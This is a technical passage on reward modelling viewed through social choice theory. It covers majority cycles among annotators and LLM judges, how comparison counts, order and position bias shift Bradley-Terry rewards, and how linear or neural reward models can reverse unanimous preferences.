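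The Jester and Sushi results of Dong and colleagues concern conflict between people, since anyone who rates each joke or ranks every type of sushi is automatically consistent. The MT-Bench judgements are direct comparisons, so they could also contain individual inconsistency. For all three datasets, Dong and colleagues report loss curves rather than the share of triples that form majority cycles. The agreement cost can be positive without any cycle, and it includes sampling noise where few people judged a pair.

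The evidence is clearer for the kind of disagreement that could produce cycles. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, studied votes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a driverless car should sacrifice in an unavoidable crash. They fitted a mixture of Bradley-Terry models, which assumes that each vote follows one of several separate sets of scores. One set, covering 59% of the human votes, favors sparing children and pregnant women. Another, covering 26%, favors sparing law-abiding, high-status people such as doctors and executives over children and pregnant women. A third covers the remaining 15%. This disagreement within the group can produce cycles even though each set of scores is consistent. The percentages don't measure how often cycles occur.

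*Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats language models as candidates and measures such as accuracy and running time as voters. It reports at least one majority cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. A subject counted if any three of six measures produced a cycle among any three models, so cycles were easy to find but not necessarily common within a subject. The figure is also weak evidence about human annotators, whose rankings probably agree more than rankings by accuracy and running time do.

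### Evidence from language-model judges

Developers increasingly use language models to compare responses, and researchers have measured cycles in these models' choices much more often. A cycle in one model's choices is individual intransitivity, and it can enter a reward model's training data without any disagreement between people.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had two OpenAI models compare answers within each of four sets of three language models. Jahan and colleagues tested three judges on long answers. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tested Llama 3 models on two public preference datasets. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) had JEV, an automated judge, compare every pair among 80 responses. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max.

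| Study | Judge | What the rate counts | Rate |
|:---|:---|:---|---:|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Prompts with intransitive choices among three answers | 4.0–8.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Prompts with intransitive choices among three answers | 20.9–22.9% |
| Jahan and colleagues | GPT-4o | Violations of transitivity | 4.7% |
| Jahan and colleagues | Llama 4 | Violations of transitivity | 12.2% |
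| Jahan and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 | Violations of transitivity | 15.3% |
| *Pairwise or Pointwise?* | Llama 3 8B | Intransitive preferences | 10.8% |
| *JEV versus LLMs* | JEV | Cyclic triples among 80 responses | 0.8% |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Max | Responses caught in an intransitive group | 68.0% |

The 68% for Qwen2.5-Max is not comparable with the other figures. Yu and colleagues count a response if a chain of preferences leads from it to other responses and back, and they treat a pair as tied if the judge's choice changes with the order of presentation. By this measure, one inconsistent choice can put every response in a loop. If a judge ranks ten responses consistently, except that it prefers the last to the first, all ten are counted, although only 8 of the 120 triples are cyclic.

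Even for ordinary cycles, the measured rate depends on the unit counted. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) therefore distinguishes the share of triples that are cyclic from the share of documents with at least one cycle. If 1% of triples were cyclic and cycles occurred independently, about 70% of prompts with ten responses would contain at least one.

GPT-3.5-Turbo did only slightly better than the 25% rate of cycles expected from random choices. Xu and colleagues suggest that it could not tell the answers apart, so its biases decided most comparisons. GPT-4-Turbo was most intransitive when the three models being compared were similar in quality, as one would expect if cycles come mainly from close comparisons.

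Stronger judges tend to have fewer cycles. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the probability of a cycle across 20 models. Part of this correlation reflects position bias, a tendency to favour whichever option appears in a particular position. Without the models that had strong position biases, the correlation was −0.60. Most of the judges in the table are now old, so their cycle rates are probably higher than those of the best current models.

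A Bradley-Terry model can fit poorly even when cycles are rare. If A beats B and B beats C, the model requires A's win share over C to be at least as large as A's over B and B's over C, a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. JEV met this condition in only 80.2% of the triples tested, although it had A beating C in 98.4%. The 114 annotators' votes also violate the condition without forming a cycle. A beats B, and B beats C with 63.2% of the votes, but A gets only 50.9% against C.

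Chawla and colleagues used this condition to test whether random error around one ordering could explain a model's inconsistent choices. Seven open-weight models repeatedly compared every pair of 50 items in four tasks, with varied prompts and both orders of presentation. The violations were larger than those in the researchers' simulations of a single noisy ordering, even when the prompt wording and order were held fixed. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

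A mixture of several consistent orderings often predicted the models' choices on unseen pairs better than one ordering did. Chawla and colleagues compare such a model to a parliament whose members have coherent but conflicting views. On moral questions, a single judge's cycles would then resemble those of a group. But the same pattern appeared on questions of fact. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third among 50 American cities by population in some of its orderings and 41st in the main one. These orderings reflect confusion about Denver rather than different values.

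Developers can also treat a judge's cycles as errors and remove them. Yu and colleagues took out the comparisons that caused intransitivity, about a fifth of their training data, before training a smaller judge. The share of responses in intransitive groups fell from 64.3% to 50.5%, but the judge's agreement with human evaluators rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

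## Order effects: which pairs are compared, when, and in what position

Reward scores can depend on which pairs of responses annotators compare, when they compare them, and which response they see first. Only the choice of pairs has a direct counterpart in voting theory.

### Agendas and missing pairs

A committee can choose among three proposals by agenda, voting first between two of them and then between the winner and the third. The Condorcet winner wins under every agenda if the majorities form a ranking, but if they form a cycle, the proposal that enters last always wins. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If A enters last, B beats C and then loses to A, so A never faces C, which would beat it. Saari traces all such dependence on the agenda to the Condorcet component of the profile, because without it the majorities would form a ranking.

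When preferences form a cycle, whoever chooses which pairs to compare can choose the winner without changing any labels. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in two thirds of comparisons. If all three pairs are compared equally often, the three rewards are equal. If developers leave out A–C, the reward model fits the other two pairs exactly, with A's reward log 2 above B's and B's log 2 above C's, so A wins. Leaving out A–B makes B the winner, and leaving out B–C makes C the winner.

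A small shortage is enough when the responses are tied. Suppose developers collect 10% fewer comparisons of A with C than of the other pairs. By symmetry, the rewards are $x$ for A, 0 for B and $-x$ for C, where

$$\sigma(x) + 0.9\,\sigma(2x) = \tfrac{2}{3} + 0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

This gives $x = 0.024$. If the starting model is equally likely to give each response and $\beta = 50$, the trained model gives A 72% of the time.

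### How unequal counts let the cycle in

The 114 annotators' majorities form a ranking, so A would win under any agenda. Their Bradley-Terry rewards still depend on which pairs developers collect. If $n_{ij}$ is the number of comparisons between $i$ and $j$, the first-order condition is

$$\sum_j n_{ij}\,\sigma(r_i - r_j) = \sum_j n_{ij}\,p_{ij}.$$

In the balanced fit, A's win share against B, B's against C and C's against A all exceed the model's prediction by the same amount, $e = 5.02/114$, or 4.4 percentage points. Suppose we keep the balanced scores but change the counts. Each response's actual wins then exceed its predicted wins by

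$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{A:}\quad & e\,(n_{AB} - n_{AC}),\\
\text{B:}\quad & e\,(n_{BC} - n_{AB}),\\
\text{C:}\quad & e\,(n_{AC} - n_{BC}).
\end{aligned}
$$

These amounts are zero when the counts are equal, so the cycle cancels in a balanced design. When B–C comparisons are scarce, B has fewer wins than the balanced scores predict and C has more, so training lowers B's reward and raises C's. If $e$ were zero, the balanced scores would satisfy the condition for any counts that still link all the responses. The scores therefore depend on the counts only through the part of the win shares that the Bradley-Terry formula cannot fit.

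To find where A overtakes B, suppose annotators compare A–B and A–C equally often, and B–C only $t$ times as often. At the crossing point A and B have equal rewards, so the model predicts an even split between them and gives both the same predicted win share $q$ against C. The conditions for A and B become

$$
\begin{aligned}
\tfrac{1}{2} + q &= \tfrac{58}{114} + \tfrac{58}{114},\\
\tfrac{1}{2} + tq &= \tfrac{56}{114} + \tfrac{72}{114}\,t.
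\end{aligned}
$$

The first line gives $q = 59/114$. Substituting this into the second gives $1 = 13t$, so $t = 1/13$. If annotators compare each of the other pairs 114 times, A wins when they compare B with C eight times or fewer.

| B–C comparisons, relative to each other pair | Highest reward | Lead of A over B |
|:---|:---:|---:|
| Equal | B | −0.141 |
| One half | B | −0.097 |
| One quarter | B | −0.053 |
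| 1/13 | A and B tie | 0 |
| None | A | 0.035 |

For arbitrary counts, the same steps put A first whenever

$$\frac{n_{AB}}{n_{AC}} + \frac{n_{AB}}{n_{BC}} > 14.$$

A therefore also wins if annotators compare it with B more than seven times as often as they compare each of the other pairs. This can happen with one unchanging group of annotators, whereas the Simpson's paradox reversals described earlier, which unequal counts can also cause, need at least two groups.

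The choice of which pairs to compare can reverse the fitted order of two players even when win rates satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, construct an example with five players. Player 2 beats player 3 in 60% of games and does at least as well as player 3 against everyone else. But the schedule includes only the pairings 1–2, 2–4, 4–5 and 3–5. Player 2 beats player 4 in 70% of games and player 4 beats player 5 in 51%, which puts player 2's fitted score 0.89 above player 5's. Player 3 beats player 5 in 99% of games, which puts player 3's score 4.60 above player 5's. The fitted scores thus imply that player 3 would beat player 2 about 98% of the time.

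Error bars don't reveal this reversal. When Tang and colleagues simulated 10,000 games on this schedule, the estimated ranges were 0.72 to 1.17 for player 2 and 4.18 to 4.68 for player 3. More games on the same four pairings would only narrow these ranges.

Real comparison data are often unbalanced. In about 1.5 million Chatbot Arena votes on 129 language models, Tang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.37 between the ratings of the two models in a battle, so strong models tended to meet strong opponents. They also rejected the hypothesis that the Bradley-Terry model generated the votes (p = 0.001), but this seems to matter little for prediction. Using one rating per model gave an average loss of 0.6607 per vote, against 0.6611 for a method that can represent cycles and 0.6619 for one that tracks a separate win rate for each pair. These votes compare whole models over many prompts, so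 the part that single ratings leave unexplained could be larger for individual responses to one prompt.

### Scores updated one comparison at a time

So far the scores have depended on the whole dataset at once. The Elo system, which Arpad Elo devised for chess, instead updates them after each game. If $i$ beats $j$, then

$$
\begin{aligned}
r_i &\leftarrow r_i + \eta\,[1 - \sigma(r_i - r_j)],\\
r_j &\leftarrow r_j - \eta\,[1 - \sigma(r_i - r_j)],
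\end{aligned}
$$

where $\eta$ sets the step size. An expected win barely changes the ratings, and an upset changes them a lot. Tang and colleagues point out that this is a gradient descent step on the Bradley-Terry loss for a single comparison. With suitably shrinking steps, its average loss approaches that of the best fixed scores as games accumulate, even if the Bradley-Terry model is wrong.

Elo updates with a fixed step size give more weight to recent comparisons. Suppose the ratings are updated after each of the annotators' 114 votes on A and B, with the usual chess setting of at most 32 points per game. A Bradley-Terry fit puts A ahead by 6 points on the Elo scale. If the 56 annotators who prefer B vote first and the 58 who prefer A vote last, A finishes more than 450 points ahead. Reversing the two blocks puts B more than 450 points ahead, even though the votes are the same and contain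 no cycle.

Sensitivity to order can be useful in chess, because players improve and decline. Tang and colleagues recomputed Elo ratings for 11.6 million online games in 100 random orders and found that the ratings from the original order were a clear outlier (p = 0.01). They take this as evidence that matchmaking changed over time, though changes in players' skill could also contribute. Responses to a prompt do not improve or decline. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual evaluation of language models, uses a Bradley-Terry fit because the models' weights are fixed, so the order of comparisons should not matter.

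Developers who keep Elo usually average over many orders. *HumorRank* (2026), a leaderboard for humour, averages ratings over 10 random shuffles and reports them beside a Bradley-Terry fit. *Auto-Research Arena* (2026) uses 4,000 shuffles. Shuffling removes the extra weight Elo gives to later comparisons but doesn't change how many times each pair is compared, so a cyclic component can still affect the averaged ratings.

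Reward-model training also processes the data in small steps, usually after shuffling it. One reason to shuffle, suggested by the running example, is that the latest annotators can have more influence than the first if a developer processes annotation batches in the order they arrived and stops early.

### When the model supplies the next comparisons

Shuffling cannot help when the results of one round determine what annotators see in the next. Developers often train a language model, collect comparisons of its new responses, fit a new reward model and train the language model again. Fang and colleagues note that statistical analyses of Bradley-Terry models usually assume that pairs are chosen independently of the items' strengths. Repeated training breaks this assumption because responses with high rewards become more common and so appear in more comparisons.

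The effect can change the winner among the 114 annotators even if no new response ever appears. Let $d_A$, $d_B$ and $d_C$ be the probabilities that the current model gives each response, and draw both responses in every comparison from the current model. A's Borda score minus B's is then

$$\frac{d_A + d_B - 14\,d_C}{114}.$$

A therefore gets a higher reward than B when C makes up less than 1/15 of the responses. B wins the Borda count because it beats C by a large margin, and that margin has less weight as C becomes rarer.

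All three responses start out equally likely. Each round uses $\beta = 10$ and fits a new reward only to comparisons from the latest model.

| After round | A | B | C | Highest reward in that round |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|:---:|
| 1 | 19% | 79% | 2% | B |
| 2 | 23% | 77% | 0% | A |
| 6 | 55% | 45% | 0% | A |
| 10 | 84% | 16% | 0% | A |

The first round favours B but nearly eliminates C. After that, almost every informative comparison is between A and B, and A wins those by 58 to 56. Training in rounds therefore resembles a runoff, in which a majority decides between the last two responses. If the developer pools old and new comparisons instead, the switch from B to A comes later, once the A–B pair has enough comparisons to pass the threshold of 14 above.

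Training in rounds doesn't reliably remove cycles either. Dong and colleagues track the probability that three responses drawn from the current model form a majority cycle. From one round to the next, this probability changes by the covariance between whether a triple forms a cycle and how much training multiplies the chance of drawing it. Nothing in the process controls the sign of this covariance, so cycles can become more common if training favours the responses that belong to them.

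Training can make cycles more common among sampled responses. Suppose A, B and C form the pure cycle, and 90% of annotators prefer any of these to a fourth response, D. If the model starts with all four equally likely, three random draws are A, B and C, in some order, with probability $6/4^3$, or 9.4%. A, B and C get equal rewards and D gets a lower one, so training gradually eliminates D and leaves the three responses that annotators disagree about. The probability of drawing the cycle then rises towards $6/3^3$, or 22.2%.

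Dong and colleagues also prove that the process can settle only where the reward is constant across all the responses the model still gives. They call such a point degenerate because the reward no longer ranks anything. That label seems too harsh in general, since a model that always gives the same good response also meets the condition. In the running example, the process approaches such a point, with A as the only response.

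In the pure cycle, the point where A, B and C are equally common is unstable. Suppose B becomes slightly more common than the other two. A beats B, so A's average win share rises and training makes A more common. This raises the win share of C, which beats A, and then of B, which beats C. The most common response therefore keeps changing, and near the even split the imbalance grows by about 7% each round at $\beta = 1$. The response users get depends on when the developer stops training.

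### Which response the annotator sees first

The position bias already mentioned for language-model judges can also affect human annotators. It is an error in the labels, not a voting paradox, and can mislead a developer who has only one annotator and two responses. An agenda, by contrast, can change the outcome even if every vote records a sincere preference.

A standard extension of Bradley-Terry adds a term $b$ for the response in first position. The probability of choosing $i$ over $j$ becomes

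$$
P(i \succ j) =
\begin{cases}
\sigma(r_i - r_j + b) & \text{if } i \text{ appears first},\\
\sigma(r_i - r_j - b) & \text{if } j \text{ appears first}.
\end{cases}
$$

A positive $b$ favours the first position and a negative $b$ the second. Statisticians use the same kind of term for home advantage in sport. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) traces this version to Davidson and Beaver (1977) and fits a separate $b$ for each language-model judge.

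If A always appears first, an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit adds the position bias $b$ to A's lead over B. With $b = 1$, A would win 73% of comparisons against an equally good response, and the fit would score A one point higher. This could easily happen if an interface always displayed the old model's answer first and the new model's second.

Showing each pair equally often in both orders, or choosing the order by a fair coin toss in a large enough dataset, removes the systematic advantage. Cai and colleagues prove that, for any single judge who follows the model above, the average of the two win shares still favours the better response. However, the average is closer to one half than it would be without position bias. Suppose A leads B by one point and $b = 2$. A wins 95% of comparisons when it appears first and 27% when it appears second, which averages to 61%. Without position bias, A would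 win 73%. An ordinary fit to the averaged data gives A a lead of only 0.45 points, which has the same effect on later training as a smaller $\beta$.

Randomising positions can also change how much weight the preferences of disagreeing annotators carry. Among the 114 annotators, suppose that the 33 who rank ABC choose purely by position in 10% of their comparisons, while everyone else is unaffected. Those choices cancel out on average, as if the annotators had abstained, so the group contributes a margin of only 29.7 for A over B instead of 33. A's average margin over B falls from 2 to −1.3, so B wins the direct comparison even though neither response has a positional advantage.

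Cai and colleagues show that developers can estimate $b$ and remove it when the comparisons link all the responses and no set of score differences could mimic the effect of display order. Showing one pair in both orders is enough to separate the order effect from the score differences. A loop of comparisons can also be enough when each pair appears in only one order, but the estimate then depends heavily on the Bradley-Terry model being right.

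Suppose annotators always see A before B, B before C, and C before A. If they have no preferences but favour the first position, their choices form a cycle. Annotators with the pure cycle and no position bias can make the same choices. The model with an order term fits both cases perfectly with equal rewards and $b = \log 2$, so it would classify a real conflict between annotators as position bias. Showing every pair in both orders distinguishes the two cases, because swapping the positions reverses a purely positional cycle but not a real one.

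Some biases remain whatever the display order. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) models position alongside features of the responses, such as how elaborate they are. A long response is long in either position, so swapping positions cannot separate a judge's preference for length from the quality of long responses.

### How large position bias is

Human annotators seem to have only a mild position bias when they compare short responses side by side. In the data used by *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), which randomised positions, people chose the second response almost exactly half the time. *SocialArena* (2026), which compares role-playing responses, reports 43.6% of votes for option B and 39.2% for option A, so B received 52.7% of the votes that went to either option. Individual annotators may still be biased, because preferences for the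 first and second positions can cancel out in the average.

The effect can be much larger when people must take in long arguments one after another. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) had human judges decide which side of a debate was right. They were correct 63% of the time when the right side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Most annotation of chatbot responses is less demanding, but comparing very long answers may come closer.

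Researchers can measure order effects more directly in language-model judges, by giving the same judge the same pair in both orders. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four judges on 1,200 pairs each and required them to pick a winner. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tested judges in several languages. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed 27 runs in which models chose between human-written and model-written texts. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) asked models which of two attributes a future update should improve.

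| Study | Judges | Share of verdicts that depend on order |
|:---|:---|---:|
| *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* | GPT-OSS-120b (lowest of four) | 24% |
| *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* | DeepSeek-V3.1 (highest of four) | 53% |
| *PRIMEAPE* | Average across judges | 35% |
| *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* | 27 runs | 8–84%, median 40% |
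| *The Assistant's Ideal Self* | GPT-5.6-Terra | 19% |

These figures include random inconsistency as well as a preference for one position. Forced choice also raises them, since a judge that considers two summaries equal still has to pick one. The direction of the changes helps to separate position preference from random inconsistency. In *PRIMEAPE*, judges chose the first position in both orders for 15.0% of comparisons and the second in both orders for 4.2%. On a dataset of summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second position in both orders 794 times and the first only once. The counts for DeepSeek-V4-Flash were far more even, at 68 and 38.

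Stronger judges tend to show less position bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) presented pairs in both orders and measured how far each judge's rate of choosing the first position was from 50%. The gap ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, and was generally smaller for reasoning and frontier models. A judge with a small gap may still change many verdicts when the order is reversed, if some changes favour the first position and others the second.

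Ignoring display order does the most damage when few comparisons are shown in swapped order. Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 judgements from 21 model judges in both orders. They then restricted the data to five order-sensitive judges, with only 5% of comparisons swapped. An ordinary Bradley-Terry fit to the pooled judgements became markedly worse at predicting human preferences, while fits with an order term remained stable.

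Position matters most for close comparisons. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that GPT-4's position bias almost disappeared when the two models differed greatly in performance, and *AudioJudge* (2025) found the same pattern for speech clips. The fixed order term $b$ predicts this pattern because it can reverse a choice only when the difference in rewards is smaller than $b$. A few mistaken labels can also reverse the majority in a close comparison, such as the 58 to 56 split between A and B.

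## Neutrality: when the model treats responses unequally

The calculations so far have mostly allowed training to give each response any score, so only the votes determine how responses rank. Real reward models compute scores from the text, so two responses with the same votes can get different scores.

### Free scores are neutral

Under a neutral rule, as before, two responses that trade votes trade places. To state this exactly, let $D$ be the recorded picks, let $F_i(D)$ be the score that a rule gives to response $i$, and let $\tau$ be any way of exchanging the responses' names. The rule is neutral if

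$$F_{\tau(i)}(\tau D) = F_i(D)$$

for every dataset, every response and every exchange of names.

Bradley-Terry training with free scores satisfies neutrality. If A and B are swapped in every recorded pick, the new loss at any scores equals the old loss with $r_A$ and $r_B$ exchanged, so the scores that minimize it are swapped too. For the 114 annotators, the swap gives A a reward of 0.165 and B a reward of 0.024, while C stays at −0.189.

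This argument also covers unequal comparison counts, provided that the counts are swapped along with the votes. If only the win shares are swapped, the argument requires equal comparison counts.

### Scores computed from features

Write $\phi_i$ for the feature vector of response $i$, such as its embedding. In the simplest case the score is linear, $r_i = \theta \cdot \phi_i$, and training chooses only the weights $\theta$. If a share $p_{ij}$ of annotators prefer $i$ to $j$ and every pair has the same number of comparisons, the balance condition becomes

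$$\sum_{i<j} \left[\,p_{ij} - \sigma(\theta \cdot \Delta_{ij})\right]\Delta_{ij} = 0, \qquad \Delta_{ij} = \phi_i - \phi_j.$$

Each comparison now pushes on the shared weights, in the direction of its difference vector $\Delta_{ij}$.

Suppose the only feature is length, and responses A, B and C have 100, 200 and 300 words. Fitting the 114 annotators' votes gives a penalty of 0.106 points per hundred words, which ranks A first, B second and C third. If A and B trade votes, a neutral rule would reverse their order. Instead, A's lead over B grows from 0.106 to 0.177 points, because the trade makes the shortest response even more popular. B can't come first on its own whatever the votes are, because a score that rises or falls steadily with length is highest for either the longest or the shortest response.

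A reward model cannot be fully neutral. If no annotator has judged responses D and E, swapping them leaves the data unchanged, so a neutral rule must give them equal scores. To rank unseen responses, a model has to use something other than votes on those responses. For example, if annotators reject several answers for the same factual error, a useful reward model gives a low score to a new answer that repeats it.

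Sharing evidence between similar responses becomes a fault when it overrides clear votes on the responses themselves. A practical test is whether more labels on a pair would correct the model's ranking of it. When a pair has only one label, evidence from similar responses may be more reliable than that label. In the length example, no number of votes for B would correct the ranking, because the model cannot represent a preference for medium length.

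That failure can occur even when the features capture every annotator's tastes, as Ge and colleagues show with a framework called linear social choice. Each annotator ranks the responses by a linear score with private weights on the features, and the reward model must be linear in the same features. Halpern and colleagues relate this setup to reward models whose developers train only the final scoring layer and keep the embedding fixed. They call it a convenient special case, because many developers train the embedding as well.

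### How a unanimous preference gets reversed

Ge and colleagues prove that a linear reward function can violate Pareto optimality, even when each annotator's preferences follow a linear reward function. That is, it can give a response a lower score than another even though every annotator prefers the first. Their proof begins with three responses, $a$ at $(2,1)$, $b$ at $(1,1)$ and $c$ at $(0,0)$. A majority of annotators rank them $a, b, c$, and the rest rank them $c, b, a$.

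With a majority of two thirds and free scores, Bradley-Terry training gives rewards of about 0.94, 0.47 and 0. Only the weights $\theta = (0.47, 0)$ produce these rewards. The second feature gets no weight because $a$ and $b$ have the same amount of it, and the first feature alone accounts for both gaps in reward.

Next, Ge and colleagues add a near-copy of each response. The copies $a'$ and $b'$ have slightly less of the first feature. The copy $c'$ also has slightly less of the first feature, but slightly more of the second. The table uses shifts of 0.1 and 0.05. Group 1, with two thirds of the annotators, has weights $(1, 4)$, and group 2 has weights $(-1, 0)$. (Ge and colleagues print $(1,1)$ for group 1, which would put $c'$ below $c$, but $(1,4)$ gives the ranking their proof needs.)

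| Response | Features | Group 1's score | Group 2's score | Fitted reward |
|:---:|:---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $a$ | (2, 1) | 6.0 | −2.0 | 0.929 |
| $a'$ | (1.9, 1) | 5.9 | −1.9 | 0.887 |
| $b$ | (1, 1) | 5.0 | −1.0 | 0.507 |
| $b'$ | (0.9, 1) | 4.9 | −0.9 | 0.465 |
| $c$ | (0, 0) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.000 |
| $c'$ | (−0.1, 0.05) | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.038 |

Both groups prefer $c'$ to $c$, but the fitted weights, about $(0.42, 0.09)$, rank $c$ above $c'$. The fit also violates pairwise majority consistency, because Group 1 is the majority on every pair and linear weights can reproduce its ranking exactly, but training produces a different ranking.

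The balance condition explains the reversal. All the annotators prefer $c'$ to $c$, but the model predicts 49%, by far its largest error. This comparison contributes little to the balance because its error is multiplied by a difference vector only 0.11 long, compared with 2.3 for the vector from $c'$ to $a$. To put $c'$ ahead, the second weight would have to be more than twice the first, which would worsen the fit on the other 14 pairs more than it would improve the fit on this one.

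Comparing a pair more often works like lengthening its difference vector, because the effects of repeated comparisons add up. If annotators compared $c'$ with $c$ five times as often as every other pair, the order would be correct. Rescaling every difference vector to length 1 also corrects the order here, but the reversal returns if annotators compare $a$ and $a'$ with $b$ and $b'$ often enough.

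The general proof uses continuity. When the copies coincide with the originals, each original comparison appears four times, so the best weights are the same as for three responses. Moving the copies a small enough distance from the originals changes the best weights only slightly, but the annotators' preference between $c'$ and $c$ is unanimous however close the two are. The proof applies to Bradley-Terry, hinge and exponential loss.

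Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that one near-copy is enough, for a total of four responses. They find the same failure with a single annotator if the weights have a fixed overall size. They describe training as allocating that size to the comparisons that reduce the loss most. With several annotators, disagreement can limit the weights in much the same way, because a large score gap on a disputed pair increases the loss whichever response it favours.

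### Larger models and the same failure

Pareto optimality and majority consistency can still fail when a more flexible reward replaces the linear one. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree, even with two features and three annotators.

In Hollender and Kraiczy's construction, two annotators care only about feature $x$ and the third only about feature $y$. Nearly all the responses lie along a path on which more $x$ comes with less $y$. A model trained only on this path can't distinguish a preference for $x$ from a dislike of $y$. The responses are placed so that the score $-x-y$ fits the votes as well as scores chosen freely for each response would, and no other polynomial of the allowed degree does. Hollender and Kraiczy then add a near-copy of one response with slightly more of both features. All three annotators prefer the copy, but the model gives it a lower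 score than the original.

Their construction needs $d(d+1)+2$ responses for polynomials of degree $d$, which is 112 for degree ten. They also prove the Pareto failure for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two units, given a suitable limit on the size of the weights. The construction for these networks uses 1,683 responses for a width of ten and about 1.5 million for a width of 100. They conjecture that the failure extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the architecture behind language models.

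In each proof, the model is fixed before the responses are chosen, so the proofs don't show that every model fails on a given dataset. A network flexible enough to give each response in that dataset its own score would recover the free-score result, in which unanimous preferences are preserved.

### What uniform comparisons restore

Hollender and Kraiczy also ask whether better data could help. For a linear annotator, only the direction of the difference vector determines which response is better. They therefore apply Pareto optimality to every direction, including those that annotators never saw. They prove that linear rewards satisfy this condition if the comparisons cover all directions uniformly, all difference vectors have the same length, and at least two annotators have different directions.

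For Bradley-Terry loss there is a short way to see this. Let $v_i$ be a vector of length 1 in the direction of annotator $i$'s weights, and let $w_i$ be that annotator's share of the votes. With uniform data, the annotator's choices add up to a push along $v_i$, by symmetry, and the model's predictions add up to a push along $\theta$. The two sides balance when

$$\theta \;\propto\; \sum_i w_i v_i.$$

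Training therefore averages the annotators' directions. If every annotator prefers one response to another, so does the average.

The lengths of the difference vectors matter as well as their directions. In a counterexample by Hollender and Kraiczy, the directions are uniform but the vectors are longer along one axis than along the other, and the reward model again reverses a unanimous preference. Lengths can vary without causing this problem if they follow the same distribution in every direction.

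Majority consistency fails even with ideal data. Suppose the preferences of 60% of annotators point in one direction and those of the other 40% point at right angles to it. The average points 34 degrees away from the majority's direction, so the reward model ranks about 19% of possible comparisons against the majority's preference. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is a defect. Under majority consistency, the reward would switch entirely from one group's preferences to the other's when the first group's share fell from 51% to 49%, and many developers would prefer a gradual change.

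### A rule that respects unanimity, and its cost

Developers could instead give up minimising a loss. Training on majority labels is not enough. It respects unanimous preferences if the model can give each response any score and every annotator ranks all the responses. But Ge and colleagues prove that every linear rule that uses only the majority's preference on each pair violates Pareto optimality for some sets of annotators.

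The proof uses four features and nine responses. Eight responses have a value of 1 or −1 on one feature and 0 on the rest, and the ninth has a value of 1/5 on all four. No linear reward can rank the ninth first, because its score is at most four fifths of the largest weight in absolute value, and one of the other eight scores that full weight. Yet the ninth wins every majority comparison. Whichever response the rule ranks above it, some group of five annotators would produce the same majorities while all preferring the ninth to that response.

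Ge and colleagues therefore propose a rule called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. It considers only rankings that linear weights can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. It gives first place to the response with the most majority wins among those that can come first in such a ranking, then fills each later place the same way. The rule satisfies Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency. It also puts a response first if a majority ranks it first, and moving the winner up in someone's ranking never makes it lose. In the six-response example, it returns group 1's ranking, with $c'$ above $c$.

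Applying the rule requires knowing which response the majority prefers in every pair and which preferences are unanimous. With so few labels per pair, developers would have to estimate both. They would also have to solve a linear program, a standard optimisation problem, for each remaining response at each place in the ranking, which comes to 55 programs for ten responses. InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts had at least four responses each, and ranking all those responses with one set of weights could take almost nine billion programs. Like training on majority labels, the rule violates reinforcement.

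*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* presents two versions of an approach that writes the axioms as constraints. Any solution of the simpler version satisfies both axioms, and any solution of the stricter one also ranks a Condorcet winner first.

### From constructed cases to ordinary training

Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical. Nobody seems to have measured how often a trained reward model reverses a preference that all its annotators share, but there are reasons to expect such reversals to be rare. Large groups seldom agree unanimously. Modern reward models are also far more flexible than a linear score on fixed features, and training can separate the embeddings of two responses that annotators distinguish.

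Unanimity is more plausible when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and annotators or language models judge each response against one principle at a time. Hollender and Kraiczy recommend interpreting the results this way. With those two principles, a Pareto failure would mean that a response gets a higher reward than one that is both more helpful and less harmful.

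The reversal in the six-response example can also affect the response with the highest reward. It seems harmless in that example because $c$ and $c'$ have the lowest rewards, so strong optimisation would nearly eliminate both. But if we invert every annotator's ranking, the order of the fitted rewards is inverted too. Every annotator then prefers $c$ to $c'$, yet $c'$ gets the highest reward. With $\beta = 50$, training would increase the probability of $c'$ relative to $c$ more than sixfold from the starting model.

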